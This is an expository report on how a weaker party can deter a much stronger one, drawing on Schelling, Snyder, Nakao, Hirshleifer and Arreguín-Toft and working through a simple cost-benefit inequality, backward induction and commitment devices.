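# How a Weaker Party Can Deter a Much Stronger One by Being Costly to Attack

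## What it means to deter by being costly to attack

Deterrence means keeping someone from doing something by making them expect to end up worse off if they do it. The idea is old and general, though much of the theory dates from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each wreck the other and neither could prevent it. This report covers a more lopsided case, in which the stronger party can attack and would probably win. The weaker party could not win and wants to avoid a fight, but it may still be safe if the stronger party expects to lose more by attacking than it would gain.

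The American economist Thomas Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that a threat can work even if carrying it out would severely hurt the person making it, as long as the other side believes it. He gives the example of people who stop trucks by walking against the lights on busy streets. A collision would hurt the pedestrian far more than the driver, but the driver brakes because losing a few seconds is better than hitting someone. Schelling explains the West's restraint over Hungary in 1956 the same way. Western governments did not think the Soviet Union was stronger than they were or likely to suffer less in a war, but it was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that Hungary did not seem worth the risk.

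In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, Schelling explains why superior strength doesn't settle the matter by distinguishing brute force from the power to hurt. When armies oppose each other directly, one side's strength cancels the other's, and whatever is left over decides the outcome. The power to hurt doesn't cancel in this way. If one country can burn another's cities, the other's ability to burn cities in return does not reduce the damage. Both sides can therefore hurt each other even though at most one can overpower the other, and a side with no hope of holding its ground may still be able to do a good deal of harm. Schelling adds, however, that a side's *willingness* to hurt depends very much on what the other side can do in return.

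The stronger party must also have something to lose and be able to understand that it could lose it. One driver can scare another into giving way at a junction, but, as Schelling notes, the same threat is useless against an unmanned vehicle.

### Denial and punishment

Defense Priorities (2025), an American foreign-policy think tank, defines military deterrence as holding coercive means in reserve to shape an adversary's cost-benefit calculation and so convince them not to act. According to *Deterrence Theory for the Coming Decade*, an enemy will hold back if he believes either that he would probably fail or that success would be too costly.

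In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment, and most later writers use this distinction. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by reducing its chance of success or increasing the losses needed to carry it out. Fortifications, missile defences and a capable army all do this. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening harm in return, whether or not the attack succeeds. The standard example is a long-range nuclear missile aimed at a city. Some weapons can serve either purpose (a cruise missile can hit a tank column or a power station), so the distinction depends partly on how the defender plans to use them.

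Punishment does not protect anything directly. Schelling observes that a nuclear reply to a Soviet attack might have killed a hundred million people but would not have helped stop the attack. A victim might therefore not carry out such a threat once attacked, a difficulty that Snyder had already counted against punishment.

### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence aims to keep someone from acting. Schelling proposed the word "compellence" for threats meant to make someone act, such as by withdrawing, paying, or handing something over. He illustrates the difference with two drivers. One who parks across a road only has to stay there, and whoever comes along decides whether to collide. One who threatens to ram the parked car to make it move has a harder job. He must reach a speed at which he can no longer stop, and do so early enough for the other driver to start the engine and pull away.

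A compellent threat usually requires its maker to move first, and it needs a deadline. In *National Security Strategy*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) gives an example of a missing deadline from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. When the Soviets told Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, that they would provide information about the weapons "in due course", he replied that he was prepared to wait until hell froze over. Slantchev calls this a dramatic statement but exceedingly bad strategy, since the Soviets could have used the wait to get their missiles working. The maker of the threat must also decide how much to demand, because "go back" leaves open how far, whereas "stay where you are" is clear enough.

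Deterrence therefore suits a weak party better than compellence. A deterrent threat can be far out of proportion to the thing it protects, because if it works nobody has to carry it out. A compellent threat often has to begin as actual harm, which the threatener must be able to keep up until the other side gives in. Weak parties have managed this. Schelling's example is the Jews in Palestine in the late 1940s, who could not expel the British but could cause enough pain and frustration to influence their decision to stay or go. The line between deterrence and compellence is not perfectly sharp. Getting someone to stop an occupation or a run of spy flights formally means preventing more of the same, but Schelling thinks it has much of the character of compellence, because the threatener has to start something. A weaker party is therefore in the best position before an attack begins.

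### The attacker's sum

In *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, the economist Keisuke Nakao (2019) models the attacker as comparing an attack with the status quo. The expected value of attacking is the benefit from winning times the probability of winning, minus the cost of fighting. The attacker does not attack if this is less than what it gets from the status quo. Denial lowers the probability of winning, and punishment raises the cost of fighting.

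When the defender is weak, it helps to split that cost in two. The attacker will certainly pay for its own fuel, losses and trouble. It may never suffer the harm threatened in return, because the attack may destroy the means of inflicting it, or because the victim may decide against using them. With this split, the stronger party attacks if

**pV − f − qrH > L**

where:

- **V** is the prize, meaning what the stronger party gains if the attack succeeds;
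- **p** is the chance that it succeeds;
- **f** is the cost of the fighting itself;
- **q** is the chance that the weaker party's means of doing harm survive the attack;
- **r** is the chance that the weaker party uses them, if they do survive;
- **H** is the harm they would do;
- **L** is what the stronger party gets by leaving the weaker one alone.

President Kennedy's budget message of 1961, which the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) quotes as one of the most authoritative statements of American policy, has q and H in a single sentence. The country needed enough retaliatory forces to survive a first strike, penetrate the aggressor's defences and inflict unacceptable losses. (Getting through the defences is a separate hurdle from surviving, but it fits most easily into q.)

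Suppose the prize is worth 100, the attack has a 95% chance of success, and the attacker would lose 5 in the fighting. Leaving the weaker party alone gains the attacker nothing, so L is 0. Before counting any retaliation, attacking is worth 0.95 × 100 − 5 = 90. The weaker party could do 1,000 of harm in return, and the chance that it would, r, is 0.5.

If q is 0.3, the expected harm is 0.3 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 150. This is more than the 90 the stronger party would gain, so it does not attack. If q is 0.1, the expected harm is only 50, so the stronger party attacks because it expects a net gain of 40.

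The attacker has the same 95% chance of winning on the battlefield in both cases. The tipping point is a q of 0.18, at which the expected harm is exactly 90, so a weapon with less than a one-in-five chance of surviving can be enough to deter the attack. If q stayed at 0.1, deterrence by denial would require the weaker party to cut the attacker's chance of success from 95% to below 55%, which means becoming nearly as strong as the attacker.

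The example depends heavily on H being ten times V. A weaker party able to do only 80 of harm would face an attack even if its weapons were certain to survive and it was certain to use them. The calculation also assumes that the attacker judges its options by their average outcome. A government that especially fears a small chance of disaster will be deterred by a lower risk of retaliation than these figures imply, while one that likes taking risks will be deterred only by a higher one.

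Nakao's model gives a more formal reason for the weak to prefer punishment. A defender divides a fixed military budget between denial and punishment, and the aggressor then decides whether to fight. The harm from punishment grows linearly with spending, but a small force adds very little to the defender's chance of winning, because Nakao assumes that the stronger army has a disproportionate advantage. In his numerical illustration, the aggressor has fighting forces of size 2. A defender who spends a budget of 0.5 entirely on denial has about a 1.5% chance of winning, which lowers the expected value of war to the aggressor by only about 0.15. Spending the same budget on punishment lowers it by 1. Denial becomes the better use of the budget only when the budget exceeds 1.51, roughly three quarters of the size of the aggressor's forces.

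Nakao concludes that a much weaker defender should put all its resources into punishment. His example is North Korea, which has spent scarce resources on nuclear weapons while its conventional forces grow obsolete. Defenders of middling strength should rely on denial alone, and only the strongest should invest in both.

But Nakao's model contains neither q nor r. It counts every unit of punishment in full, as though the attack could never destroy it and the victim would always carry it out. With the more favourable odds from the example above (0.3 and 0.5), punishment is worth only 15% of what Nakao assumes, and the switch to denial comes at a budget of about 0.5 instead of 1.51. A very weak defender should still choose punishment, but the range of budgets for which this is true is two thirds smaller. Nakao also cites two empirical studies, one by Pape and one by Toft and Zhukov, which concluded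 that denial works better than punishment. His result seems safest as a claim about parties with no real prospect of denial.

### Why appearances matter

Every term in the inequality is the attacker's estimate, because the attacker decides whether to attack based only on what it believes the values to be. The true values determine what happens after an attack.

Schelling illustrates this with a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who supplies explosives to London anarchists. The police know who he is and could easily overpower him, but they leave him alone because he carries a charge in his jacket and keeps one hand on the detonator. A young companion asks why the police would believe he would do something as absurd as blow himself up. The chemist answers that having the means to kill doesn't protect him by itself, and that he is safe because the police believe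 he has the will to use them. In terms of the inequality, the detonator makes q very high, and his reputation raises r. Whether he would actually press it matters only if someone tries to arrest him.

The opposite case is a real threat that the other side doesn't know about. Slantchev's example is the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets have built a device that will automatically poison the whole atmosphere if a nuclear weapon explodes on their territory, but have not told the Americans. With such a device, q and r are both near 1 and H is enormous, but it doesn't deter the Americans because they don't know it exists.

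The attacker can misjudge q in either direction. Suppose that in the numerical example q is 0.3 but the attacker believes it is 0.1. The attacker goes ahead expecting to gain 40, when it should expect to lose 60. The weaker party would have prevented the war if the attacker had known the true value of q. With the opposite error, a vulnerable party stays safe because the attacker overestimates q.

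The attacker also estimates L, which writers on deterrence seem to neglect more than the other terms. A threat has to come with an assurance. Schelling argues that "one more step and I shoot" can deter only if it also conveys that stopping will prevent the shot. An enemy who expects an attack whatever he does has more reason to strike first. With q at 0.3, attacking is worth −60, which is enough to deter when L is 0. But if the stronger party comes to think there is a 20% chance that the weaker one will use its weapons even if left alone, then leaving it alone is worth −200, and the weapons that had deterred an attack now make attacking look like the better option.

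### Other ways to avoid attack

A weak party has other means of staying safe, and it is easy to run them together with deterrence. They change different terms.

Hiding lowers p, because an attacker who cannot find the target is unlikely to succeed against it. An attacker who does not know the target exists never calculates whether to attack it. But hiding can conflict with deterrence, because a threat deters only those who know about it. In his message, Kennedy spoke of "making clear to any potential aggressor" that enough forces would survive. A defender can resolve this conflict by advertising that it has the means to do harm while concealing where they are, which raises q.

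If the stronger party fears the weaker one, leaving it alone carries a risk, which lowers L. The weaker party can raise L again by showing that it is harmless. But a harmless party has almost no qrH. In the example, its attacker would have 90 to gain and nothing to fear. Harmlessness therefore helps against an attacker moved by fear but is nearly useless against predation, which is taking from another by force for gain rather than out of hostility.

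Tribute also raises L, by paying the stronger party to stay away. Even a small threat of harm greatly reduces the tribute needed. When q is 0.1, attacking is worth 40, so a payment slightly above 40 is enough to keep the peace, instead of the 90 needed if the weaker party had no means of harm. Slantchev illustrates the problem with tribute by imagining the United States giving the Soviet Union economic aid for every year in which it did not invade Western Europe. The payments never end, and they may strengthen the enemy enough to encourage the attack they were meant to prevent. Tribute is the crudest way to raise L. Trade can also raise it, and a party can lower V by making itself worth less to whoever seizes it.

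Finally, a weak party can find a protector. This may lower p or raise f if the protector helps with the defence, but much of the protection can come from the protector's power to punish the attacker. The doubtful term is then r, because the protector has to be willing to suffer for someone else. Schelling remarks that no one doubted American troops would defend California, while he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. American soldiers were stationed in Europe partly to raise r. They did little to change p, since the Red Army was much stronger than NATO's conventional forces, and Slantchev is clear that the American contingent could not have won a land war against it. But a Soviet invasion would have had to kill tens of thousands of Americans, and after that, he argues, the United States would have had to fight even if it cared little for Europe itself.

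When a weaker state relies on an ally to deter attack, its safety also depends on the ally's other concerns. Defense Priorities argues that American commitments to allies now exceed the country's capabilities and interests, and that the United States should cut them back. If Washington took that advice, some allies would become less safe even though their own behavior and their enemies' strength had not changed.

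## What changes when one side is far stronger

In the earlier example, where the prize was 100 and q was 0.3, the attacker expected to lose 60 by attacking. Now suppose the attacker becomes far stronger.

The attacker's chance of winning, p, was already 95%, so it can rise by only five percentage points, which are worth 5. The cost of the fighting, f, can also fall by only 5. Even if the attacker were certain to win without losses, it would value the attack at 100 before counting retaliation, up from 90, and an expected harm of 150 from retaliation would still deter it. Once a party expects to win easily, further improvements in p and f hardly matter.

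A much stronger attacker can reduce the survival chance q much further. It may have sensors that find hidden weapons, missiles that arrive before anyone can respond, and defences that stop most of the weapons that survive. If q drops from 0.3 to 0.15, the expected harm halves to 75, and the invincible attacker now expects to gain 25.

The prize may be worth more too, because a more capable party can often make better use of what it seizes. An oilfield is worth little to people who cannot refine oil. If V doubles to 200 and q stays at 0.3, the invincible attacker expects to gain 50. V could also shrink, since a very capable party may be able to make what it would otherwise have taken.

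Some effects of strength favour peace. A rich, complex society has more that can be destroyed, so H may rise with the attacker's wealth. A party with little to fear from its neighbour also loses less by leaving it alone, which raises L.

Rearranging the inequality gives the harm that the weaker party must be able to do:

**H > (pV − f − L) / (qr)**

The size of the weaker party's army matters here only through its effects on p and f. For an invincible attacker with a prize of 100, an L of 0 and an r of 0.5, the required harm is about 670 when q is 0.3, 2,000 when q is 0.1, and 20,000 when q is 0.01. So the weaker party does not need to match the attacker's forces if it can do harm that is large compared with the prize and has a reasonable chance of delivering it.

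### Deterrence of the strong by the weak

French strategists built a national policy on this reasoning. France in the 1960s could not match the Soviet nuclear arsenal, but General Pierre Gallois argued in *Stratégie de l'âge nucléaire* (1960) that it did not need to, because a French force only had to threaten more damage than conquering France was worth. The policy became known as deterrence of the strong by the weak. The principle behind it became known as proportional deterrence, because the harm a country must threaten is proportional to its value to the conqueror. A country worth a tenth as much needs to threaten only a tenth as much harm, if its weapons are as likely to survive an attack and be used, and if the conqueror would lose almost nothing in the fighting itself.

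General André Beaufre, writing a few years later, gave more weight to the effect of a small force on a wider confrontation. Soviet leaders already had to guess what the United States would do in a crisis. Once France could also start a nuclear exchange, they had to guess what France would do too, and whether its decision would draw in the Americans. On this view, American weapons provide part of the threat that protects France.

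Gallois seems right that a smaller country needs to threaten less harm, but the attacker still multiplies that harm by q and r, and being small can lower both. A small arsenal may have a low q because fifty bombers at a few known airfields are much easier to destroy than a thousand missiles scattered across a continent. It is also exposed while its owner is still building it. The value of r can be low because the weaker side risks annihilation if it retaliates. French leaders would have had to order the strike knowing that the Soviet Union could then destroy France entirely.

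### Unequal stakes

The same war can matter much more to one side than to the other. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, used this difference to explain why industrial powers kept losing to poorly armed nationalists after 1945. The insurgents in Indochina and Algeria could not invade France, whereas France was occupying their countries. Each war was therefore "total" for the insurgents and "limited" for the French.

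France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000. After 1946 it sent nearly 200,000 troops and still lost. The battle of Dien Bien Phu, which ended French resistance in 1954, involved only 3% of the French forces in Indochina, but according to Mack it destroyed the government's political ability to send more. The United States also had plenty of strength that it didn't use in Vietnam. At the peak of the ground war in 1968, fewer than one in 400 Americans was serving there.

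The cost of the war to their own people wore these governments down, because it was large compared with the value of a prize that most of the governments could do without. In the inequality, f has to be large compared with V, but it can still be a tiny fraction of what the stronger party could bear. Mack adds that the stronger side usually started out confident of victory. That confidence helps explain why costs that eventually drove these powers out had not deterred them from fighting.

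Biologists describe a similar imbalance between predators and prey. In *Arms Races between and within Species* (1979), Richard Dawkins and John Krebs called it the life-dinner principle: the rabbit runs faster than the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A fox that loses the race can try again, so natural selection acts more strongly against slow rabbits than against slow foxes. The principle concerns abilities that evolve over many generations, and outrunning a fox is a form of denial. But the fox's small stake also matters for deterrence, because even a modest chance of a crippling injury can outweigh the gain of one dinner.

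The stronger side doesn't always have less at stake. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, points out that strong states often convince themselves that a distant war is vital. Before the South African War of 1899–1902, British leaders thought that the empire depended on India, India on the sea route past the Cape, and the sea route on controlling the Cape Colony. They concluded that they had to resist the independence demands of two tiny inland republics. A stronger party can also become more determined once it has joined a fight, as Arreguín-Toft thinks the Americans did in Vietnam and the Soviets did in Afghanistan.

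He also shows how much the weaker side's methods depend on the attacker's restraint. Guerrillas survive by avoiding battle, which leaves their farms, towns and families in the enemy's hands. Boer commanders chose guerrilla war partly because they trusted British civility. The British then put civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died. In the Caucasus, thick forests helped the Murids hold out for decades, until the Russians cut down the trees and brought up heavy artillery. An attacker that wants the land but doesn't need the people on it can avoid much of the burden that defeated France in Algeria.

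### The paradox of power

*The Paradox of Power*, by the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1991), gives another reason to expect weaker parties to do better than their resources suggest. Poorer contenders have good reason to put relatively more into fighting, and they often improve their position against richer ones as a result.

In the model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, an online implementation of Hirshleifer's model, writes this as E + F = R, where E is productive effort, F is fighting effort and R is the side's total resources. Everything that the two sides produce goes into one pool, and their fighting efforts determine how they split it. Side 1's share is

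**F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)**

where m is the decisiveness of conflict. When m is 1, the shares are in direct proportion to the fighting efforts, so a side that fights twice as hard gets twice as much. When m is higher, a small advantage in fighting brings a bigger advantage in income.

Suppose that m is 1, that each unit of effort that either side puts into production adds one unit to the pool, and that the two sides start with 150 and 50 units. In equilibrium, both put 50 into fighting. The richer side produces 100 and the poorer side produces nothing. They split the 100 equally, so both end up with the same amount even though one started with three times as much as the other.

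The richer side would gain nothing by moving any of its other 100 from production into fighting. One more unit of fighting would raise its share of the pool by half a percentage point, worth 0.5, but would also take away a unit of production, half of which it would have kept. The poorer side's gains and losses balance at the same level of effort, which happens to be everything it has.

When the two sides have resources of 190 and 10, the poorer side can no longer match what the richer side spends on fighting. It spends all 10 and would spend more if it had more. The richer side spends about 35, which leaves 155 to divide. The poorer side started with 5% of the resources but gets 22% of what remains, or about 35. The richer side gets about 121.

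These results change considerably when fighting is more decisive. The table applies the same formula at higher values of m.

| Decisiveness (m) | Poorer side's income, resources 150 and 50 | Poorer side's income, resources 190 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 35 of 155 (22%) |
| 2 | 32 of 86 (38%) | 15 of 159 (10%) |
| 3 | 23 of 82 (28%) | 9 of 164 (5%) |
| 4 | 17 of 81 (21%) | 6 of 167 (3%) |

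In both columns, the poorer side's share of income falls below its original share of resources at an m between 3 and 4. Above that point the richer side gets relatively richer, as Hirshleifer expected for sufficiently decisive conflicts. When the two sides start with resources of 190 and 10, the poorer side ends up with less than 10 even at an m of 3.

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) later tested the model in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*. They ran 24 experiments with 279 participants and found support for the paradox. The results are reasonable evidence of how people behave in a contest with these rules, but they can't show whether real conflicts have the same rules.

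Some real conflicts probably don't fit a formula based on the ratio of efforts. Under that formula, a side that doesn't fight gets nothing, so the poorer side always has a reason to put something in. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, instead lets the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' forces, which makes peace, submission, insurgency and war all possible outcomes. Cruz and Torrens (2019), in *The paradox of power revisited*, find that the paradox can hold for struggles inside a group and fail for struggles between groups. This is because the less productive members of a group give up less by arming, while in a struggle between groups the more productive side can mobilise resources more easily.

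The paradox concerns a continuing struggle and has little direct bearing on deterrence. The richer side never decides whether to attack, it cannot finish the poorer side off, and neither side suffers harm in return. *The Costs of Conflict*, a paper on the economics of arming, notes that Hirshleifer's models involve taking by force but no actual battle, and that the conflict destroys no resources. The model does show that a poor opponent can cause a richer one large losses. The side that starts with 190 ends up 69 worse off, and would give up a good deal for a way out, either through a settlement or through a single campaign that ended the struggle permanently.

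An experiment by Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, using a related conflict game, comes closer to deterrence because defeated players could destroy resources before the winner took them. This made victory worth less without making the losers any better at winning. When the players did not meet repeatedly, it could reduce the effort put into fighting and leave the group better off overall.

### What the record of unequal wars can show

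Arreguín-Toft has counted how often the weaker side wins. He measures a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halves the stronger side's figure because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. A war counts as unequal if the stronger side is still at least five times as powerful. The American war in Vietnam had a ratio of about 53 to 1.

In the 2005 book that followed his article, Arreguín-Toft reports that the stronger side won 71.5% of 200 such wars between 1800 and 2003. Its success declined steadily:

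| Period | Stronger side won |
|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 48.8% |

These figures somewhat overstate the success of the weak, at least if the book counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong, as the article does.

Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy, either direct (aimed at the enemy's armed forces) or indirect (aimed at the enemy's will to fight). The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both used the same kind, but the weaker side won 63% of those in which they used opposite kinds, as when a regular army chased guerrillas. Opposite-strategy wars also lasted longer, 4.86 years on average compared with 2.69, which gave the stronger side's public time to tire of them.

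The article's counts imply only about 22 opposite-strategy wars out of 170, so the 63% is a rough figure. Such wars also leave most of the rise in the stronger side's defeats unexplained. They grew from 5.9% of all wars in the first half-century to 22.2% in the last. If each kind of war had kept its average result, that shift would have raised the stronger side's rate of defeat by about six percentage points, but the actual rise was 39 points. Something else must have changed, perhaps through the spread of nationalism or modern small arms, both of which Arreguín-Toft discusses as rival explanations.

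We could learn little about deterrence even from perfect records of wars, because an attack that the stronger side decides against never becomes a war. Suppose there are 100 confrontations between strong and weak parties. In 50, the stronger side judges an attack too costly and leaves the weaker one alone. In 30, the weaker side gives in without fighting. The other 20 become wars, and the stronger side loses 6 of them. If the stronger side instead held back in only 10 cases and the weaker side gave in 70 times, with the same 20 wars and 6 defeats, the stronger side's defeat rate in war would still be 30%. But the weaker side would escape conquest only 16 times, rather than 56.

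Studies of how often the strong win can miss cases where the weaker side submits without fighting and cases where it is defeated with few battle deaths. Both are common enough to matter. An article on Rome in Small Wars Journal argues that many peoples accepted Roman dominance because fighting on any terms looked hopeless. Arreguín-Toft's definition of war requires an average of 1,000 battle deaths a year, which excludes takeovers so one-sided that hardly anyone dies in battle. These may include some of the most complete victories of the strong.

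The wars that do appear are also an odd sample because each began after someone decided that fighting was worthwhile. They probably include an unusual number in which the stronger side underestimated the costs. A fairly high risk of losing does not necessarily deter an attacker. One that put its chance of success at 71.5%, with a prize of 100 and fighting costs of 5, would still value the attack at 66.5 before counting retaliation.

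### An attack that costs nothing

Unequal strength alone doesn't make war sensible, because the two sides could agree to a split that reflects their strength and avoid the cost of fighting. In *Causes of War* (2024), a survey of the formal theory, Baliga and Sjöström show that if both sides agree on the balance of power, dividing the disputed resource in proportion to military strength leaves each better off than a war would. A party with a 5% chance of winning would keep 5% of the resource. This result assumes that war is costly and that neither side can gain by striking first.

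People find this kind of agreement harder to reach in practice. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, had participants bargain under the threat of a fight. The balance of strength did not affect the likelihood of conflict when the experimenters proposed a settlement, but unequal pairs fought more often when participants chose their own demands. The outcomes reflected the difference in strength, but each side had to guess how much the other would claim.

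As the stronger party's chance of winning approaches certainty and its costs approach zero, the share it will accept approaches everything. Suppose that it can win at no cost and also without warning, so that the weaker party has no time to use its weapons or move them out of reach. Then p is 1, and f and q are both 0. The inequality reduces to

**V > L**

The harm H no longer affects the attacker's decision, because the attacker multiplies it by zero. A weapon that could do a million units of harm deters no better than one that could do ten, and the weaker party's resolve makes no difference either.

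Attacking without warning matters as much as attacking without losses. If an attacker was certain to win without losses but had to give an hour's notice, q might be close to 1, and a sufficiently destructive weapon would still deter it. The more harm the weaker party could do, the surer the attacker must be of surprise. With a prize of 100 and an r of 0.5, the attacker can accept a q of up to 0.2 if the weaker party could do 1,000 of harm. If the harm is 1,000,000, q must be below 0.0002, or one chance in 5,000. Few attackers in history could have been that confident about a plan they had never tried, though some writers on AI think a superintelligence could be.

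If an attacker really is in that position, threats won't deter it. The weaker party is safe only if the stronger one gains at least as much by leaving it alone as by taking what it has.

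## Whether the weaker party would carry out its threat

Even if an attack leaves the weaker party's weapons intact, the weaker party still has to decide to use them. The earlier examples assumed a 0.5 chance that it would. An attacker who wants a better estimate of r has to consider what the weaker party will prefer after the attack.

Suppose the weaker party's possessions are worth 300 to it, and an attack would take 100 of that value. The stronger party would gain a net 90, as before. The weaker party's weapons are certain to survive the attack and would do 1,000 of harm to the stronger party, but if the weaker party uses them, the stronger party will destroy everything it has left. Each outcome in the tree below lists the stronger party's payoff first, then the weaker party's.

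```
The stronger party chooses:
 ├─ leave alone ................. 0, 0
 └─ attack
     The weaker party chooses:
      ├─ submit ................. 90, −100
      └─ retaliate .............. −910, −300
```

Game theorists solve a game like this by starting from the last decision, a method they call backward induction. After an attack, the weaker party loses 100 if it submits and 300 if it retaliates, so it submits. The stronger party can work this out in advance, so it attacks and gains 90. The threatened harm of 1,000 does not deter the stronger party because it expects r to be 0.

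In another pair of plans, the weaker party retaliates if attacked and the stronger party leaves it alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party could do better by changing only its own plan. But it is an equilibrium only because the stronger party never attacks, so the weaker party never has to carry out its threat. The plan to retaliate fails a stricter standard that the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975, which requires players to choose sensibly at every point in the game, including points they never expect to reach.

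But the attacker doesn't have to be sure of retaliation to hold back. It stands to gain 90 from attacking and to suffer 1,000 of harm from retaliation, so it will hold back if it thinks r, the chance of retaliation, is above 9%. A remedy therefore only has to raise r from zero to about 10%.

### Large attacks and small ones

The weaker party has only 300 to lose. If it retaliates, it therefore loses all 300 however much the attacker has already taken, while its loss from submitting depends on the size of the attack.

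| Attacker takes | Loss from submitting | Loss from retaliating | Extra loss from retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 300 | 290 |
| 100 | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

A party facing annihilation gives up nothing by retaliating, so a slight wish for revenge or a faint hope of stopping the attack partway is enough to make it retaliate. But a party that has lost only a border village would sacrifice everything else by retaliating. A chance of retaliation as low as 1% would cancel the attacker's gain if the village is worth 1% of what the attacker would lose to retaliation. However, an attacker who works out what the defender would do after losing the village will put the chance at zero.

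An attacker can exploit this by taking everything in small pieces. Schelling's example is a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades about without going any deeper. Before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

Suppose the stronger party takes 10 at a time. When the weaker party has 10 left, it loses the same amount by submitting as by retaliating, and a slight wish for revenge makes it retaliate. The stronger party therefore stops there. When the weaker party has 20 left, it would lose all 20 by retaliating but only 10 by submitting, because it knows the stronger party will stop at the next step. So it submits. The same reasoning applies at every step back to 300, and the stronger party ends up with 290. If it had taken 1 at a time, it would have ended up with 299.

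In *Double deterrence*, the political scientist Frank Zagare (2023) says he thinks low-level conflicts are very hard to deter. He thinks Russia might have invaded Ukraine even if Ukraine had kept the nuclear weapons left on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up. A weaker party can better deter small seizures if it can also do small amounts of harm, because answering a seizure worth 10 with damage worth 20 may not provoke a war of destruction. It would still suffer losses by retaliating for something already lost, and its main reason to do so would be to discourage the next seizure.

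### Ways of making the threat believable

Some harm follows from an attack without anyone deciding to inflict it. A poisonous toad kills the dog that eats it, and an army that shells an industrial region may contaminate the land it hoped to occupy. Since r is then 1, a loss of 100 deters as much as a loss of 1,000 that has a one-in-ten chance of happening. But an attacker that understands the danger may be able to avoid it, for instance by using different weapons. The weaker party also can't adjust this kind of harm to fit the offence.

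When harm does require a decision, the weaker party can try to commit itself beforehand. Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, distinguishes two ways of doing this. A party that burns its bridges removes the "submit" branch from its own part of the tree, so the stronger party has to choose between 0 and −910. A party that ties its hands can still submit but makes doing so more painful, perhaps by staking its reputation on resisting. In the example, the added pain would have to exceed 200 for the weaker party to prefer resisting.

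Slantchev points out that burning bridges, like the device in *Dr. Strangelove*, helps only if the other side knows about it. Announcing that the bridges are gone isn't enough, because a party would benefit from saying so whether or not it was true.

A device that retaliates automatically commits the weaker party most completely to its threat, but it can go off by mistake. Suppose the chance of this is 1% a year and a mistake brings the same ruin as a war. After about 40 years, the chance that a mistake has happened is one in three. The weaker party's expected loss is then 100, as much as the attack would have taken. The risk of an accident also lowers L, which gives the stronger party a reason to look for a way to disable the device.

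In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described a less drastic method, the threat that leaves something to chance. A party that would never choose disaster may still be willing to create a risk of one. Suppose the stronger party has seized the 100, and the weaker party responds with a military alert that will last until the stronger party withdraws. Each week, the alert has a 10% chance of getting out of control and ending in full retaliation.

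If the stronger party stays for a week, it has a 90% chance of keeping its gain of 90 and a 10% chance of losing 910. On average it loses 10, so it does better to leave at once and get nothing. The weaker party would accept the risk even if the stronger party took a week to leave. It would have a 10% chance of losing 300 and would otherwise get its possessions back. Its average loss would be 30, compared with a certain loss of 100 from submitting. Both sides calculate sensibly at every step, and a stronger party that foresees this doesn't attack.

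This seems the best of the remedies that depend on a decision, because the weaker party only has to do something it would want to do after an attack. But it needs a situation that neither side fully controls. The weaker party has less reason to go on alert if the stronger party can end the alert by force, or can persuade it that the stronger party will never leave. The risk also has to be real, so sooner or later one of these alerts may end in the disaster.

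### Anger as a commitment

People do retaliate at a loss, often because they are angry. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank gives the example of a man, Jones, who owns a $200 briefcase. If someone steals it, Jones can recover it in court, but he will lose $300 in earnings. A thief who thinks Jones cares only about money will expect to get away with stealing it. But if the thief knows that Jones would give up a week's pay to see justice done, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones doesn't lose the money.

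In the tree, a victim who values revenge at more than 200 will retaliate, so the stronger party leaves the victim alone. Hirshleifer had made a similar argument in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). He distinguished feelings that respond to what the other person does, such as anger and gratitude, from standing attitudes such as malice. Anger helps to deter, but malice undermines a threat because the other side also needs assurance that it won't be harmed if it holds back.

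Anger has the advantage of needing no equipment. But the attacker has to be able to see it in advance, and displays of anger can be faked. A person with a real temper also suffers the full consequences whenever someone misjudges him. Anger is less dependable in governments than in individuals, because a cabinet may have hours or weeks to think, and some of its members will realize that revenge will get their own families killed.

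Cold War strategists nevertheless relied on something like anger. According to Zagare, Bernard Brodie, a founder of nuclear strategy, wrote in 1959 that deterrence works only if the enemy expects his victim to be "vindictive and irrational" if attacked.

### Zagare's objection to classical deterrence theory

In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare sees a contradiction at the centre of classical deterrence theory. Classical theorists modelled nuclear rivalry as a game of Chicken, in which each side can cooperate or defect, and the conflict that results if both defect is the worst outcome for both. That seems to rule out a deliberate war. But peace isn't an equilibrium either, because if one side cooperates, the other does better by defecting. To explain why peace lasted, the theorists had to assume that each state was rational when the other's threat deterred it, but irrational when it threatened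 mutual destruction itself.

Zagare and Marc Kilgour built an alternative in which players choose rationally at every point. They call a threat *capable* if the other side would rather keep the status quo than suffer the threatened action, and *credible* if the threatener would rather carry it out than concede. "Credible" here refers to the threatener's own preference, not the attacker's estimate of r. These preferences can vary from one player to another, whereas in Chicken conflict is always the worst outcome for everyone.

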